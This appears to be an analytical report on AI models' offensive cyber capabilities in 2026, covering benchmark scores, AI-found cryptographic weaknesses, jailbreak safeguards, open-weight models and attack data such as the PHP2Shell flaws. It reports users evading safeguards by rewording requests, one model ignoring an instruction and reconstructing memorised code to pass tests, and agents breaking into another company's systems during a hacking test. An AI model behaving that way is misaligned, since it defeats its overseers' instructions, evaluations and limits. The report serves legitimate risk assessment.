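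Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber security. Under the company's rules, a model qualifies if it can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In tests led by experts, Astra built a chain of exploits that ran commands on a computer as soon as its browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of a hardened operating system.

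Irregular was more restrained. It thought Astra could pose a real risk to systems in use, but wrote that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI did not name the browser or operating system it had tested. OpenAI also did not explain how much its experts had helped the model, which matters because the rating depends on the model working without people.

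Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers because the model still needed people to complete large operations. The company wrote that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability", though the model was getting closer to the upper tier. That tier requires a model to run whole operations alone and develop new offensive methods. A model that only wrote excellent exploits could therefore be rated "Critical" by OpenAI but stay in Anthropic's lower tier.

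Anthropic has since given vetted organisations access to a newer model, which it describes in *Claude Mythos 5.2* as "highly capable for cybersecurity". That phrase would fit Mythos 5.1 equally well, so it isn't evidence of further progress.

### Tests that became too easy

By September, several tests could no longer measure the best models' hacking ability. In April, according to Anthropic, no public exploit test was hard enough for Mythos Preview. Academic researchers produced two harder ones within about a month. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It records how many of 16 steps a model completes toward running code of its choice. Less than four months later, Astra scored 100%.

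OpenAI was wary of that score because the flaws were public and Astra might have seen them in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August. Astra's score fell to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorisation may explain part of the drop, but the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit. Astra still did much better than Sol on the new test, and in one attack it used two previously unknown flaws, which it cannot have memorised.

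Mythos 5.1 did less well on the original ExploitBench. It averaged 11.8 of the 16 steps without being prompted to continue, and it produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs across two versions of the test. Anthropic warned that its results might not be comparable with other companies', so the gap between the two models is uncertain. The success rate on Anthropic's Firefox test is already 98%, which leaves almost no room to show improvement. The company dropped another test, CyberGym, because its models had effectively reached the maximum score.

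The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and the cheaper Opus 5 all found a flaw in about 80% of attempts on OSS-Fuzz, although Opus 5 was far worse at writing exploits. Either the models have stopped getting better at finding flaws or the test can no longer detect the improvement. Epoch AI noted in June that every public test of finding flaws in source code was already too easy for the best models. The zero-days that Astra found and Sol missed are some evidence of progress, but Astra may have succeeded partly because it was better at proving that a suspected flaw was real.

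### Did progress speed up?

CyScenarioBench allows the best comparison over time. Irregular has run it on models from several companies and confirmed to Epoch AI that the scores published by June were comparable. Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored 29.2%. Mythos 5 scored 36.7% in June, and Astra reached 59% by September.

Sol's 27% was lower than either Anthropic score, so part of Astra's gain over Sol was OpenAI catching up with Anthropic rather than an advance in the frontier. Astra scored about 1.6 times as high as Mythos 5, the best model on this test in June.

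Progress was still fast. Astra had doubled Mythos Preview's score two months before Epoch AI's older trend line would have reached Mythos Preview's level, around November. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump, the best models might have stayed near its level until then. The best score rose by 22 percentage points in the 12 weeks after Mythos 5's release, compared with 7.5 points in the nine weeks before it.

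Three scores from two companies are weak evidence of a trend, and going from 37% to 59% may take more or less skill than going from 15% to 37%. Anthropic's progress over the summer was also more modest, with four more targets at the top grade of OSS-Fuzz and a rise of about ten points on Firefox. The case for faster progress after June therefore depends heavily on Astra. The best models probably stayed ahead of the pre-2026 trend, but it is much less certain that they pulled further ahead of it.

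### HAWK and the RSA numbers

Most of these tests concern mistakes in software, but AI also helped researchers attack the mathematics that secure software relies on, starting with HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Researchers at Leiden University and elsewhere had designed HAWK to remain secure against quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

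July's most widely reported AI result in cryptography was an attack on HAWK found by Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher ran several copies of the model together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on organising the work. One copy dismissed the key idea too early, and a second copy then made it work. The project took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

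HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the grid, but nobody knew whether this could be done for HAWK's lattice until Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's code takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, according to The Hacker News (2026).

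The attack generally halves HAWK's effective key strength, roughly, so its designers would have to double the key length to restore the original security. Larger versions are still impractical to break. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and longer keys would have removed much of that advantage. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack.

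The cryptographer's blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) described the attack as significant but said it contained no fundamentally new mathematics. According to the blog, the model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than people had. That is less impressive than inventing a new method, but it is also worrying, because other cryptographic schemes may have had just as little scrutiny.

The same Anthropic post describes an improved attack on a version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. The attack is still impractical because it requires 2^105 specially chosen messages encrypted with the same key. The model found the method in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If that ratio is typical, the number of people able to check such results will limit how quickly anyone can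 rely on them.

The attack on HAWK is poor evidence about the models that came after the warning, because it came from Mythos Preview, which dated from April. Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, but the public did not learn of it until 28 July, so most people could not have taken it into account in their expectations on 22 June. The attack does show that an existing model could do more than the industry knew.

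The RSA results in September depended more on engineering. RSA is a widely used encryption system whose security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its two prime factors. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge, according to Scientific American. The largest one that anyone had publicly factored had 829 bits (binary digits), a record set in 2020.

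Ivezic reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with Devin, the company's coding agent. On 19 September Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number with Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026), so anyone can multiply them to check. According to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026), Claude had adapted existing software to run on graphics processors, and the calculation took ten days and about 30 years of processor time across many machines.

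The agents used no new mathematics. They did specialised programming that people could have done, and used idle computers that most people do not have, so it is hard to say how much of the record is due to AI. A modern RSA key usually has 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, estimates that breaking one would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring the 896-bit number. Old 1,024-bit keys are a more realistic concern. Weis thought many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break them.

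Neither result was an attack on a live system. Nobody had put HAWK into service, and Anthropic's code broke only a small version that HAWK's designers had provided as a challenge. The RSA numbers were puzzles, and knowing their factors does not let anyone decrypt another person's data.

### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

A more serious disclosure came on December 2, when the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had reported "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption that can resist quantum computers.

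Three days later, the companies gave a few more details in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. NIST's newer standards for resisting quantum computers do not share these weaknesses. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

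These discoveries are the strongest evidence for the capability reading. They affect systems in use, unlike the HAWK attack, and they concern the underlying mathematics, whereas the RSA records came from faster calculation. Two of the six agencies behind the June statement also confirmed them publicly. But outsiders cannot judge how large the weaknesses are. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quoted experts as saying there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies' statement two days later is consistent with this, because a mathematical weakness can greatly reduce the computation an attack needs and still leave it impractical.

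The companies said these weaknesses were unrelated to another Anthropic result, made public a few days earlier. Otto reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind some of the newer NIST standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that, against the current standards, the attack would need vastly more computation than older attacks that were already far from practical. They expected someone to improve the attack, but did not know whether improvements would ever make it practical.

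### Was the industry surprised?

The findings disclosed in December seem to have surprised even the companies that build the models. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to the newer cryptography in several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Companies do not normally bring forward such a large project by years when events go as expected. Progress in quantum computing could have contributed to the decision, but the companies announced the change together with the AI findings.

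OpenAI's handling of Astra is weaker evidence of surprise. In August, OpenAI paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and it later delayed parts of the model's development and release. That suggests the company's safeguards were not adequate for the model's hacking ability. But OpenAI was also responding to an incident that did not involve Astra, in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a hacking test. OpenAI had also defined its "Critical" level before any model reached it, so it had at least considered that one might.

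Other industries' views are much less clear because there is no record of what they had expected in June. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University who has worked on cryptography, told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that he was "fairly surprised to see a warning like this from the NSA". He was surprised that the agency had decided to issue a warning, and he could not have known what the models had found.

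The NCSC's 2025 forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely in the period to 2027 has held so far. Astra's 59% score on CyScenarioBench makes the forecast look less likely to keep holding, because each success was a complete multi-stage attack. But these were test scenarios, and Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which are the most likely to require an advanced attack.

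## Did the strongest hacking abilities become widely available?

By early December 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with weak safeguards that came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. No published test had shown an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview at carrying out whole attacks. The public could also use closed models at least as capable as Mythos Preview, but their developers blocked most requests for help with hacking.

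### Closed models on general sale

The agencies may have meant that the strongest hacking abilities would become widely available within months. If GPT-5.5 was capable enough to count, that had already happened two months before they published their statement. OpenAI released it to the public in April, and AISI had found it about level with Mythos Preview.

Releasing high-scoring models to the public probably wasn't enough to make the strongest hacking abilities widely available, because a test score shows what a model can do, which may be more than its developer lets customers do with it. AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that they had switched off the system-level safeguards of American closed models to measure the most the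 models could do. The public versions keep those safeguards on. By mid-August the two bodies counted four publicly released closed models that had finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, but a customer who asked one of them to attack a company would not necessarily have got the same help.

Some people could get around the safeguards. The hacker whose files reached OALABS Research had done so with the older GPT-5.2 by rewording his requests. In June, then, people willing to work at evading GPT-5.5's safeguards could use its hacking ability, but they are a much smaller group than "almost anyone".

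The US government let Anthropic restore its two disabled models in stages. It approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the decision on X. Mythos 5 stayed restricted, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

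Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter, a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter has a wide safety margin, so it also blocks requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. A programmer fixing a login page, for example, may get an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead. Because of this margin, someone who fools the filter slightly should get help only with those harmless requests, and would need a much better trick to get help with a full attack.

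Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company also thought it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It promised to give government testers early access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security.

OpenAI and Anthropic kept similar restrictions on later models. Both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at writing exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In December the public could use Claude Fable 5.2, while Anthropic reserved Mythos 5.2 for organisations it had vetted. The public got much better closed models after June, but with restrictions on using their hacking abilities.

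### AISI's comparison in July

In July, AISI published the most detailed measurement of the open-weight gap. It tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, and V4-Pro from another Chinese company, DeepSeek. For each, AISI found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

The first part used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the same closed models were still the closest matches.

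GLM-5.2 kept up with its closed equivalents at all four difficulty levels, but only 8 of the 70 tasks were at expert level, while 43 were at the two easiest. Eight tasks provide limited evidence about performance at expert level, where Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had outperformed other models.

AISI also tested the models on its cyber ranges, where they did less well. On one range, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking when it was new. AISI gave these results less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also couldn't tell whether a stalled model lacked the skill for the next step or had failed to sustain a long plan.

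AISI estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate strictly applies only to GLM-5.2, because V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on The Last Ones. In separate tests, CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate, but they don't help if the model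 can never complete one of the steps.

### Kimi K3's single success

Moonshot AI, also based in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and later published its weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. UK AISI and CAISI had tested it by then and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far below the best closed models.

On ExploitBench, the test built from 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

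Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it, in April, so a model that anyone could soon download had repeated its best-known result within four months. The first version of Mythos Preview had finished three times in ten, but ten attempts each are too few to show which model is more likely to finish. That version had, however, completed an average of 22 steps, five more than Kimi K3, and it was far better at writing exploits. The testers noted that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task.

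### When should an open-weight model have caught up?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months gives a simple estimate that an open-weight model would match it between 7 August and 7 November. For GPT-5.5, which came out in late April, the same calculation gives late August to late November. With the older lag of six to ten months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027.

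In early June, AISI warned that open-source models could soon have hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. But in July, AISI cautioned that the lag it had measured between open-weight and closed models was "not predictive of whether future open weight models will replicate" the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The open-weight models it tested had caught up with closed models from before those jumps.

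The estimate of August to November assumes that open-weight developers would copy a sudden jump as quickly as they had copied gradual progress. On Epoch AI's trend line, closed models would have reached Mythos Preview's level only in about November 2026. If open-weight models followed that line four to seven months behind, they would reach that level between March and June 2027.

### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

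Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, near the start of the estimated period. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Vetted security partners tested it in the meantime. Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

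Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed its improvement over GLM-5.2 entirely to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Only two months separated the two models. 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site, reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code.

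On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The Anthropic team found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

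Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own restrictions work. CAISI, which has no products to sell, had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI's judgment supports the model's ranking among open-weight models, but not a tie with Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) uses the word "nears", which fits the evidence better.

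The security company Irregular found a clearer shortfall when it tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once each, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Even if GLM-5.3 had completed those three on every attempt, it would have averaged only 23%, below the 29.2% that Mythos Preview had scored on the same benchmark. If Irregular used comparable scenarios and scoring for both models, GLM-5.3 had not caught up.

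Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of GLM-5.3's scores for finding flaws. Its researchers had planted flaws in open-source code that the model might have seen in training. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by spotting what has changed, but that would not help it find an unknown flaw in the original. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so this concern is not limited to GLM-5.3.

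The most practical test came from Epoch AI and used Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, sometimes publishes the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the corrected browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could work out the flaws from those fixes and build attacks on six recent Firefox releases. An attacker could have read a victim's files and stolen saved passwords just by getting the victim to load a web page. The computing cost about $1,000.

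GLM-5.3 had a big hint in that experiment, because someone else had already found and fixed the flaws. Mythos Preview also started from known flaws when it wrote its 181 Firefox exploits in April, so both tests involved the same broad skill. The tests were too different to rank the models, but GLM-5.3 could evidently do dangerous work on a current product with hundreds of millions of users.

### Why general benchmarks show a shorter gap

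In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking tests to match GLM-5.3 with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. This gap may look wider than AISI's because the two organisations counted from different dates. AISI measured the time between release dates, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compared the best open-weight model in late October with closed models from "6-7 months ago". GLM-5.3's weights had been available for almost two months by then, so the gap at release would have been roughly four to five months.

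Counting back from late October also leads to the weeks around Mythos Preview's announcement, but this doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview. If an open-weight model scored halfway between the best closed model of March and Mythos Preview, the first closed model to reach that score would still be Mythos Preview, so the lag would be the same as if the open-weight model had equalled it.

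General benchmarks give shorter lags. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of overall ability to find the first public closed model that equalled each open-weight one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

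| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | Best at each date | 4 months |
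| Raschka | General ability, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Part of the difference arises because Raschka counted only closed models available to the public, and noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Closed models' hacking ability also jumped unusually far in April, and the measured lag keeps growing until an open-weight model makes the same jump. The gap also seems to be larger for long attacks. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out, but its 17 steps on The Last Ones were close to the average of 16 for Opus 4.6, which was by then more than five months old.

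GLM-5.2 is an exception to the pattern. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model from the previous December, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February. By that measure, it was six months behind in overall ability but only four months behind in hacking. A developer can evidently close one gap faster than the other by concentrating on it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the model most likely to prove these estimates wrong. Its general score equals that of Claude Fable 5.1, which came out five months after Mythos Preview. If its hacking ability had risen in line with its general score, it would have passed Mythos Preview at hacking in November. Kimi K3's results show that this isn't a safe assumption, and AISI had listed no test of K3.1 Pro by late November.

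### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

In June, Anthropic cut off every user's access to Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. Z.ai could not do the same with GLM-5.3, because people who have copied the model's weights can run it on their own machines and pass it on. Z.ai can't see what they do with it, and although it can release a safer version, it can't make them switch.

Safeguards are hard to preserve on open-weight models. A company that runs its own closed model can place a classifier between the model and the user, block an account, or fix a weakness as soon as someone reports it. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the classifier. The developer can train the model to refuse, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily undo that training.

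Attackers may not need to get around a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Z.ai's two-week delay gave its partners a little time to prepare, but users of GLM-5.3 will permanently have whatever abilities the model had in August.

Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital's security team can run one without sending confidential data to an outside company, and no developer or government can withdraw it while the team is using it.

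### From a test score to a novice's attack

Published tests measure what a model does when specialists use it. AISI's staff defined the goal and started the model inside an undefended network designed to contain a path to the target. A novice would have to choose a victim, break into the victim's network, notice when the model made mistakes and find a way to profit. GLM-5.3 has hundreds of billions of parameters, so the novice would also need powerful computers or a company willing to host the model.

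The model may not follow instructions reliably either. When Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. An expert might notice a model ignoring an instruction to avoid detection on a victim's network, while a beginner might find out only after the intrusion triggered an alert.

Criminals may also see no reason to use the most advanced abilities. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argued that most attackers want easy money and do no more work than they have to. Old, well-known flaws still get them into plenty of organisations, so they don't need a model that can discover new ones. But Sanabria expected criminals to adopt AI quickly if it became good enough to run the whole attack.

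The Anthropic engineers who got an exploit from Mythos Preview overnight and the careless hacker in the OALABS case are some evidence that novices can accomplish a lot with AI. But the engineers had their employer's tools and a model without public safeguards, and the hacker was a single case. To measure how much GLM-5.3 helps novices, researchers would have to compare people without security training who use it with a similar group who use only ordinary hacking tools.

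## Did attacks and defences change after the warning?

Defenders found and fixed very large numbers of vulnerabilities in the autumn of 2026, but there is little public evidence that successful attacks also increased. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that British officials saw the surge in discovered flaws as evidence that the transformation was under way, although experts had "not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation". The attack reading therefore had little support more than four months after the warning. The planning reading had more, partly because of an emergency in October involving PHP, a programming language that most websites use.

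### Attackers were already using AI

In May, the month before the warning, Google's threat researchers identified the first attacker using a zero-day exploit that they believed AI had helped to develop, according to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. SecurityWeek's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* adds that a prominent cybercrime group built it to get around two-factor authentication, which protects an account with a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, in case someone steals the password.

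The group had planned a wide-scale attack. Google wrote that its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented that from happening", while The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reported that the company had stopped the attack before it started. Google's wording is more reliable, because nobody can be sure what the criminals would have managed. Google also documented groups backed by China, North Korea and Russia using AI to research vulnerabilities, and malware that used Google's Gemini model.

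One more AI-built zero-day after June would only continue this pattern. A series of them, or one that criminals used successfully against thousands of victims, would be stronger evidence for the attack reading.

Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, went further in April, telling a conference in Glasgow that frontier AI was already enabling adversaries to discover and exploit vulnerabilities at scale, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the November report that exploitation had not kept up with discovery. Perhaps attackers were mostly using AI for intrusions they would have carried out anyway, in which case their use of AI could grow a lot without adding many victims.

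### British incident figures

The NCSC's annual reviews allow a comparison of two years, each running from September to August. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives the earlier figures, and Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) gives the later ones.

| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents needing the NCSC's support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
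| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6%, incidents needing support fell by 21%, and nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. The last figure probably overstates the real fall, so it is weaker evidence against the warning than it looks. In April Horne said that his teams were handling four nationally significant incidents a week and that the rate had held fairly steady since October. Six months at that rate would produce more than 100 incidents, but the NCSC counted only 80 for the whole year. It almost certainly counted incidents differently for the two figures. For example, it may have raised its threshold, or the weekly figure may have included incidents left over from earlier weeks.

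The count had also more than doubled the year before, from 89 to 204, when no model was as capable as Mythos Preview. A similar jump after June would therefore not have been enough to show that new models were the cause.

Even a consistent count would be a weak test of the June forecast, because only ten weeks of the 2026 review year fell after the warning. If the rate of attacks had doubled on 22 June, the annual total would have risen by only about 19%. Attacks are also rare enough that a ten-week count varies a lot by chance. At a constant average rate of four a week, the expected count would be about 40, but the actual count could easily be anywhere from 28 to 52.

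Constantin reports that most successful attackers still got in through known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen login details or social engineering (tricking people). In large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. This fits the NCSC's expectation that AI would improve old techniques before it created new ones. But it does not rule out a larger role for AI, because a phishing email counts as phishing whether a person or a model wrote it.

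Other official figures help establish a baseline but stop too early to test the forecast. RUSI reported that hostile states were behind about 75% of the 200 or so infrastructure incidents in its figures, which run to May. New Zealand's NCSC handled three "highly significant" incidents from January to March, its first since the 2021/22 financial year, according to its *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026). The centre published that on 22 June, the same day as the warning. Comparing a later quarter with 2025 would therefore include a rise that began before the warning.

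### How quickly attackers strike

The agencies had warned that AI was shortening the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its exploitation. Before June, that time was already down to hours for some flaws. On 23 March, researchers published details of a flaw in the online shop software Magento, and *Magento PolyShell* (MacDonald, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting it within hours.

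Much the same happened after the warning. On 17 July the security company Searchlight Cyber disclosed a way for an outsider to take over sites that run WordPress, the popular publishing software. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026) reports that others posted working attack tools within hours and that scanning for vulnerable sites began immediately. Elastic also saw signs of the attack on its customers' machines.

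The two cases show that attacks within hours of disclosure were not new in July, though they cannot establish an average and both accounts come from firms that sell or provide security services. For a company that patches once a month, a fall in the time between disclosure and attack from three hours to one matters much less than a fall from three weeks to three hours would have. For the most attractive targets, attackers could become much faster than they were in March only by striking before a fix was available.

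### The October PHP emergency

Attacks and defences changed in October. In *PHP2Shell*, Tsai (2026) collected early accounts of two flaws in PHP, which runs about 70% of websites. An outsider could use the flaws to run code on a server without logging in, then steal data, alter the site or leave a way back in. The Next Web reported in October that security researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models and had told the PHP project.

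According to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the flaws affected every PHP version from 5.4.0, released in 2012, to 8.5.11. So nobody had publicly identified them for about 14 years, even though they were in some of the most widely used code in the world.

Word of PHP2Shell leaked before the PHP team released its fixes on 21 October. Until then, site owners could not install the update that Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP developer, said was the only real protection. Some took their sites down. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world.

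On 17 October, four days before the fixes came out, Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its honeypots, decoy servers that attract attackers and record what they do. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the fixes came out. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports millions of attempts by 22 October.

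Reports seem to conflict on how bad the PHP2Shell attacks were. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) described "large-scale evidence of exploitation". A day later, *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that criminals had had "limited success", even though the head of Cloudflare, which protects many websites, saw a huge rise in targeted attempts. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

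Counting attempts and successes separately resolves most of the conflict. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) gives both counts for the company's own decoys. By the evening of 28 October, GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 internet addresses, an average of about 500 per address, and had confirmed two successes, both from the same address.

Two in 209,276 is not the success rate against real websites, because an attempt can succeed only on a server that runs a vulnerable version, and many decoys merely imitate one. Nine addresses attacked OffSeq's decoys in the first 48 hours, for example, but those decoys could not be exploited, so the attacks don't show who could have succeeded against a vulnerable server. The number of attempts is also an unreliable measure of harm, because a single automated tool can send thousands of them.

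The timing is more informative. GreyNoise recorded the first successful attack a week after the fixes, when attackers had had time to compare the old and new code. In those two intrusions, the attacker did little more than confirm that the attack worked. If AI had made it easy for anyone to turn a published fix into a reliable attack, GreyNoise would probably have seen more successes sooner. Attackers may have avoided its decoys, though, or saved their best tools for more valuable targets.

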